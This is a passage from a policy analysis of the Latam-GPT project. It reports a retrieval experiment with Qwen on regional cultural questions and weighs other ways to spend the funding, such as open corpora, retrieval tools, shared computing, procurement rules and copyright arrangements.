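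For ordinary retrieval, they split the articles into passages of up to 512 tokens. An encoder turned each passage into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar lists. It did the same for each question and its four possible answers, and Qwen received the five closest passages.

The researchers also tried a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things. It might link "memela" to "Puebla" through "comes from". A Mistral model extracted about 135,000 links from the articles. A method called G-Retriever then selected a connected group of links for each question, and a small trained network summarised them in a form Qwen could use.

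The table compares each method with Qwen on its own, using this formula:

reduction in errors = 1 − (100 − new score) / (100 − old score)

| What Qwen received | Correct answers, % | Reduction in errors, % |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and options | 60.2 | – |
| The closest links, as a list | 75.6 | 39 |
| A connected group of links (G-Retriever) | 89.7 | 74 |
| The same, from a graph built with the test questions in view | 91.4 | 78 |
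| Five passages of ordinary text | 93.4 | 83 |

The paper's abstract gives 72 per cent for the standard graph, but its conclusion gives 74, which matches the scores. Nobody could get the 78 per cent in practice, because the researchers used the test questions and answer options to choose which facts to put in the graph. They included that version only to estimate how good a graph could be.

Ordinary text did best overall, because turning an article into links loses information. The graph of links scored higher only on food, at 93.0 per cent against 87.4. It also shortened Qwen's input from 2,814 tokens per question to about 875. Extracting the links cost 72 euros, and each training run of the network took just under three hours. On 397 Portuguese articles about literature, ordinary retrieval raised the score from 53.4 to 93.2 per cent.

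Retrieval also takes little computing with a model this small. The usual rule is two operations per parameter for each token, so Qwen needs about as much computing to process 2,814 tokens as Latam-GPT needs for 120. Qwen's weights take up about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits, compared with 140 for Latam-GPT, so a small town hall could run it on one ordinary graphics card.

### An open-book exam

These gains are inflated because the researchers searched the same articles that the questions came from.

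The search was also easier than in real use because it covered only articles on the right subject, at most 1,515 of them, and its query included the four possible answers. Someone asking a chatbot where the memela comes from would not include the answer, "Puebla", in the question. CENIA's corpus is more than 20,000 times as large as the collection in the experiment, so a search of it would return many more passages that look relevant but aren't.

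A real collection would contain the answers to only some questions. If that share is *c*, and irrelevant passages do no harm, Qwen's expected score would be:

expected score = c × 93.4 + (1 − c) × 60.2

The score would be 76.8 per cent if the collection contained half the answers, and 63.5 per cent if it contained a tenth of them. Irrelevant passages probably do some harm, so the real scores would be lower.

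Even so, retrieval could work much less well than hoped and still reduce errors more than Latam-GPT does. It would match Latam-GPT's 3 per cent reduction in errors on CHOCLO if the collection held the answers to about 4 per cent of the questions. The comparison is rough because the tests differ and a larger model has fewer gaps in its knowledge for retrieval to fill.

*Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Dev, 2025) reports less favorable results for retrieval. Web search improved models' scores on multiple-choice questions about national cultures, but a purpose-built knowledge base helped less, partly because it covered too little. Human raters did not think the answers based on web search showed more familiarity with the culture, and search made models more likely to make stereotyped judgments.

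Retrieval may therefore help a chatbot say when a festival takes place but not talk like someone who has been there. Training may work better for Digevo's plan to serve airline customers who use local slang, though nobody has published a test of how well Latam-GPT handles slang.

CENIA could compare the two approaches by giving Latam-GPT, Llama Instruct and Google's Gemma the same passages from its partners' archives and asking them the 500 Trueque questions, which came from people rather than articles. If Latam-GPT did no better than Llama when both had the passages, there would be little reason to train another model for factual knowledge.

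### Four other ways to spend it

The table gives a rough judgment of how much each option would help with the five claims that Boric and others made under the word "sovereignty".

| Option | Accurate representation | Skills | Safety from refusal | Share of income | Say in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared open corpus and tests | Much | Some | Little | Some | Some |
| Retrieval tools | Much, for facts | Some | Some | Some | Little |
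| Shared computing | Little by itself | Much | Some | Some | Little |
| Procurement rules | Some | Little | Some | Some | Much, at home |
| Another model like Latam-GPT | Little, on present evidence | Much, for its builders | Some | Little | Little |

An open corpus would let local firms build products without negotiating with dozens of libraries, though foreign firms could use it too. The tests would also let governments that never train a model check a seller's claims before buying.

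Retrieval tools would make better use of text that CENIA already has. An encoder with about 570 million parameters could index the whole corpus for roughly 1,000 dollars, assuming the same price per operation as in Latam-GPT's training. The actual cost might be several times that, but Microsoft's 250,000 dollars in cloud credit would easily cover it. Most of the money would go on staff to check permissions, correct bad scans and keep the service running.

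With retrieval, an agency can also change models without losing its regional knowledge, because the texts are stored separately. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns Europe that adopting Chinese open-weight models uncritically only replaces one dependency with another. The same is true of a Latin American agency that runs Qwen, but with ordinary retrieval it could switch to Gemma and keep the same texts. A graph like the one in the experiment would be harder to move, because the researchers trained its network for one model.

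Shared computing would mainly help researchers. At 4 dollars per chip-hour, 550,000 dollars would buy 137,500 hours, or 500 hours each for 275 projects. But rented hours would still leave researchers dependent on American clouds, and 550,000 dollars is far too little to build a large computing centre. Globethics (2026), a position paper on AI in the region, lists several countries' renewable energy among the region's strengths, and that energy could one day help power shared computers.

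Brookings describes a type of training that needs much less computing, called low-rank adaptation. Instead of changing a large table of parameters, W, engineers keep it fixed and train two thin tables, B and A:

adapted table = W + B × A

If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains 67 million numbers. An adapter made of two thin tables, each 16 numbers wide, has only 262,144 numbers to train, or 0.4 per cent of that total. Brookings imagines separate adapters for Argentine tax filings, Brazil's Pix payments and Chile's public health insurance, each ready in days instead of months. An agency can reverse any forgetting by removing the adapter, which restores the original model. Adapters inherit the base model's biases and its way of splitting text into tokens, but so does Latam-GPT.

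### Rules for public buyers

Procurement rules cost little to write. If all 15 countries in the alliance asked bidders for their scores on the same secret regional test, foreign companies would have a commercial reason to improve. Rules that make it easier to change supplier would also help, because the market is concentrated. Three providers account for about 88 per cent of American companies' use of AI through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models and would gain from such rules.

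These rules could include recommendations from the digital rights organisation Access Now. Its guide to an AI law for Latin America, Giandana Gigena's *Guía esencial para una ley de inteligencia artificial*, calls for transparency, protection of personal data and studies of AI's impact on human rights. A health ministry could apply all three to a contract with OpenAI or to an application built on Latam-GPT. After CENIA released Latam-GPT, Giandana Gigena asked in *La receta para una inteligencia artificial con sabor latinoamericano* (2026) which steps the region should put first. Access Now's *Openness in AI development* (2026) presents openness as a path to long-term independence.

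Governments would need staff to enforce the rules. The Inter-American Development Bank's framework, *Modelo de referencia para políticas de IA en el sector público*, repeats a diagnosis from CENIA's own index that the region has "mucho plan y poca acción" (a lot of planning and little action). Governments could get some technical help from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. In October 2026 it presented GENIE.AI, an open-source framework that governments can use to train, test and run public models without depending on a particular supplier, according to Inversor Latam's *La UIT encabeza un plan para democratizar la IA* (2026).

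### What can people learn only by training a model?

Soto's comparison with studying magnetic resonance imaging without a scanner is fair, because some problems appear only during a large training run. Engineers who train a large model learn to split the work among more than a hundred chips, recover when one fails, and notice when a learning rate is erasing what the model knew, none of which they would learn by subscribing to ChatGPT.

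Downloading someone else's weights doesn't teach these skills either. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) accepts that adopting open models reduces Europe's problems with money and staff, but argues that access alone does not bring knowledge or the ability to steer a technology and replace its suppliers.

But Soto's comparison may be a better argument for shared computing than for Latam-GPT. Hundreds of researchers can use a scanner again and again, and they could do the same with a cluster of chips. A training run happens once, and the people who take part learn the most from it. Other researchers can study the finished model, but they could already do that with Llama.

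Spending the money on small models would give many more people practice in training them. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes around $350 of computing, about a thousandth of what Latam-GPT's main run used. The price of that run would pay for about a thousand student projects. Students would learn to clean data, test models and choose learning rates, but not to coordinate chips across many machines. A region that wants both kinds of experience could pay for many small runs and an occasional large one.

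Defenders can also point out how little Latam-GPT cost. Its first budget was 550,000 dollars, or about 37,000 for each of the 15 countries, which would not have transformed AI research in any of them. The promise of a model may also have persuaded libraries to share text that they would not have given to a project that only collected data. If so, the region could not have built the same corpus by spending the money on data alone.

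That is a fair defence of version 1.0, but it is less convincing for a second version, because CENIA already has the corpus and the partners. Rivero suggests judging the project against a region that only consumes AI made elsewhere. It would be fairer to compare spending the next half million dollars on a model with the best other use of the money, which now seems to be finishing the data, tests and retrieval tools.

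### Whose texts are they?

Publishing the corpus would help foreign companies at least as much as local ones. OpenAI could add the 297 billion tokens to its training data at almost no cost, while a start-up in Montevideo would have to pay for chips. Publication would help models represent the region accurately but do less to increase its share of AI income.

CENIA could publish the corpus under a licence that forbids commercial use, but breaches would be hard to detect. Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the strict definition of open source AI requires. A library in Lima therefore has little chance of finding out whether a developer trained a model on the library's archive.

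The people who wrote the texts have rights too. *Between Algorithms and Rights* compares responses to a questionnaire on copyright and AI from Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Paraguay and a Central American and Caribbean group. It finds that most of these countries, apart from Brazil, have no specific legislation and no workable exception that allows AI training. CENIA therefore has to rely largely on permissions.

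Retrieval raises a different copyright problem than training does, because it gives the model the author's own words, which it may quote to the user. A novelist might accept training but refuse retrieval. But retrieval also gives the owner more control. A library can keep the files on its own server, answer searches, charge commercial users and remove a text the same day without retraining a model.

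Some communities may not want their material to be open. According to Mozilla, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. CENIA's translation work with Mapuche and Rapa Nui communities could use similar terms. For the rest of the corpus, CENIA could publish laws and old newspapers in full and leave recent books with their owners, who could make them searchable, though researchers could then study those books only by searching them.
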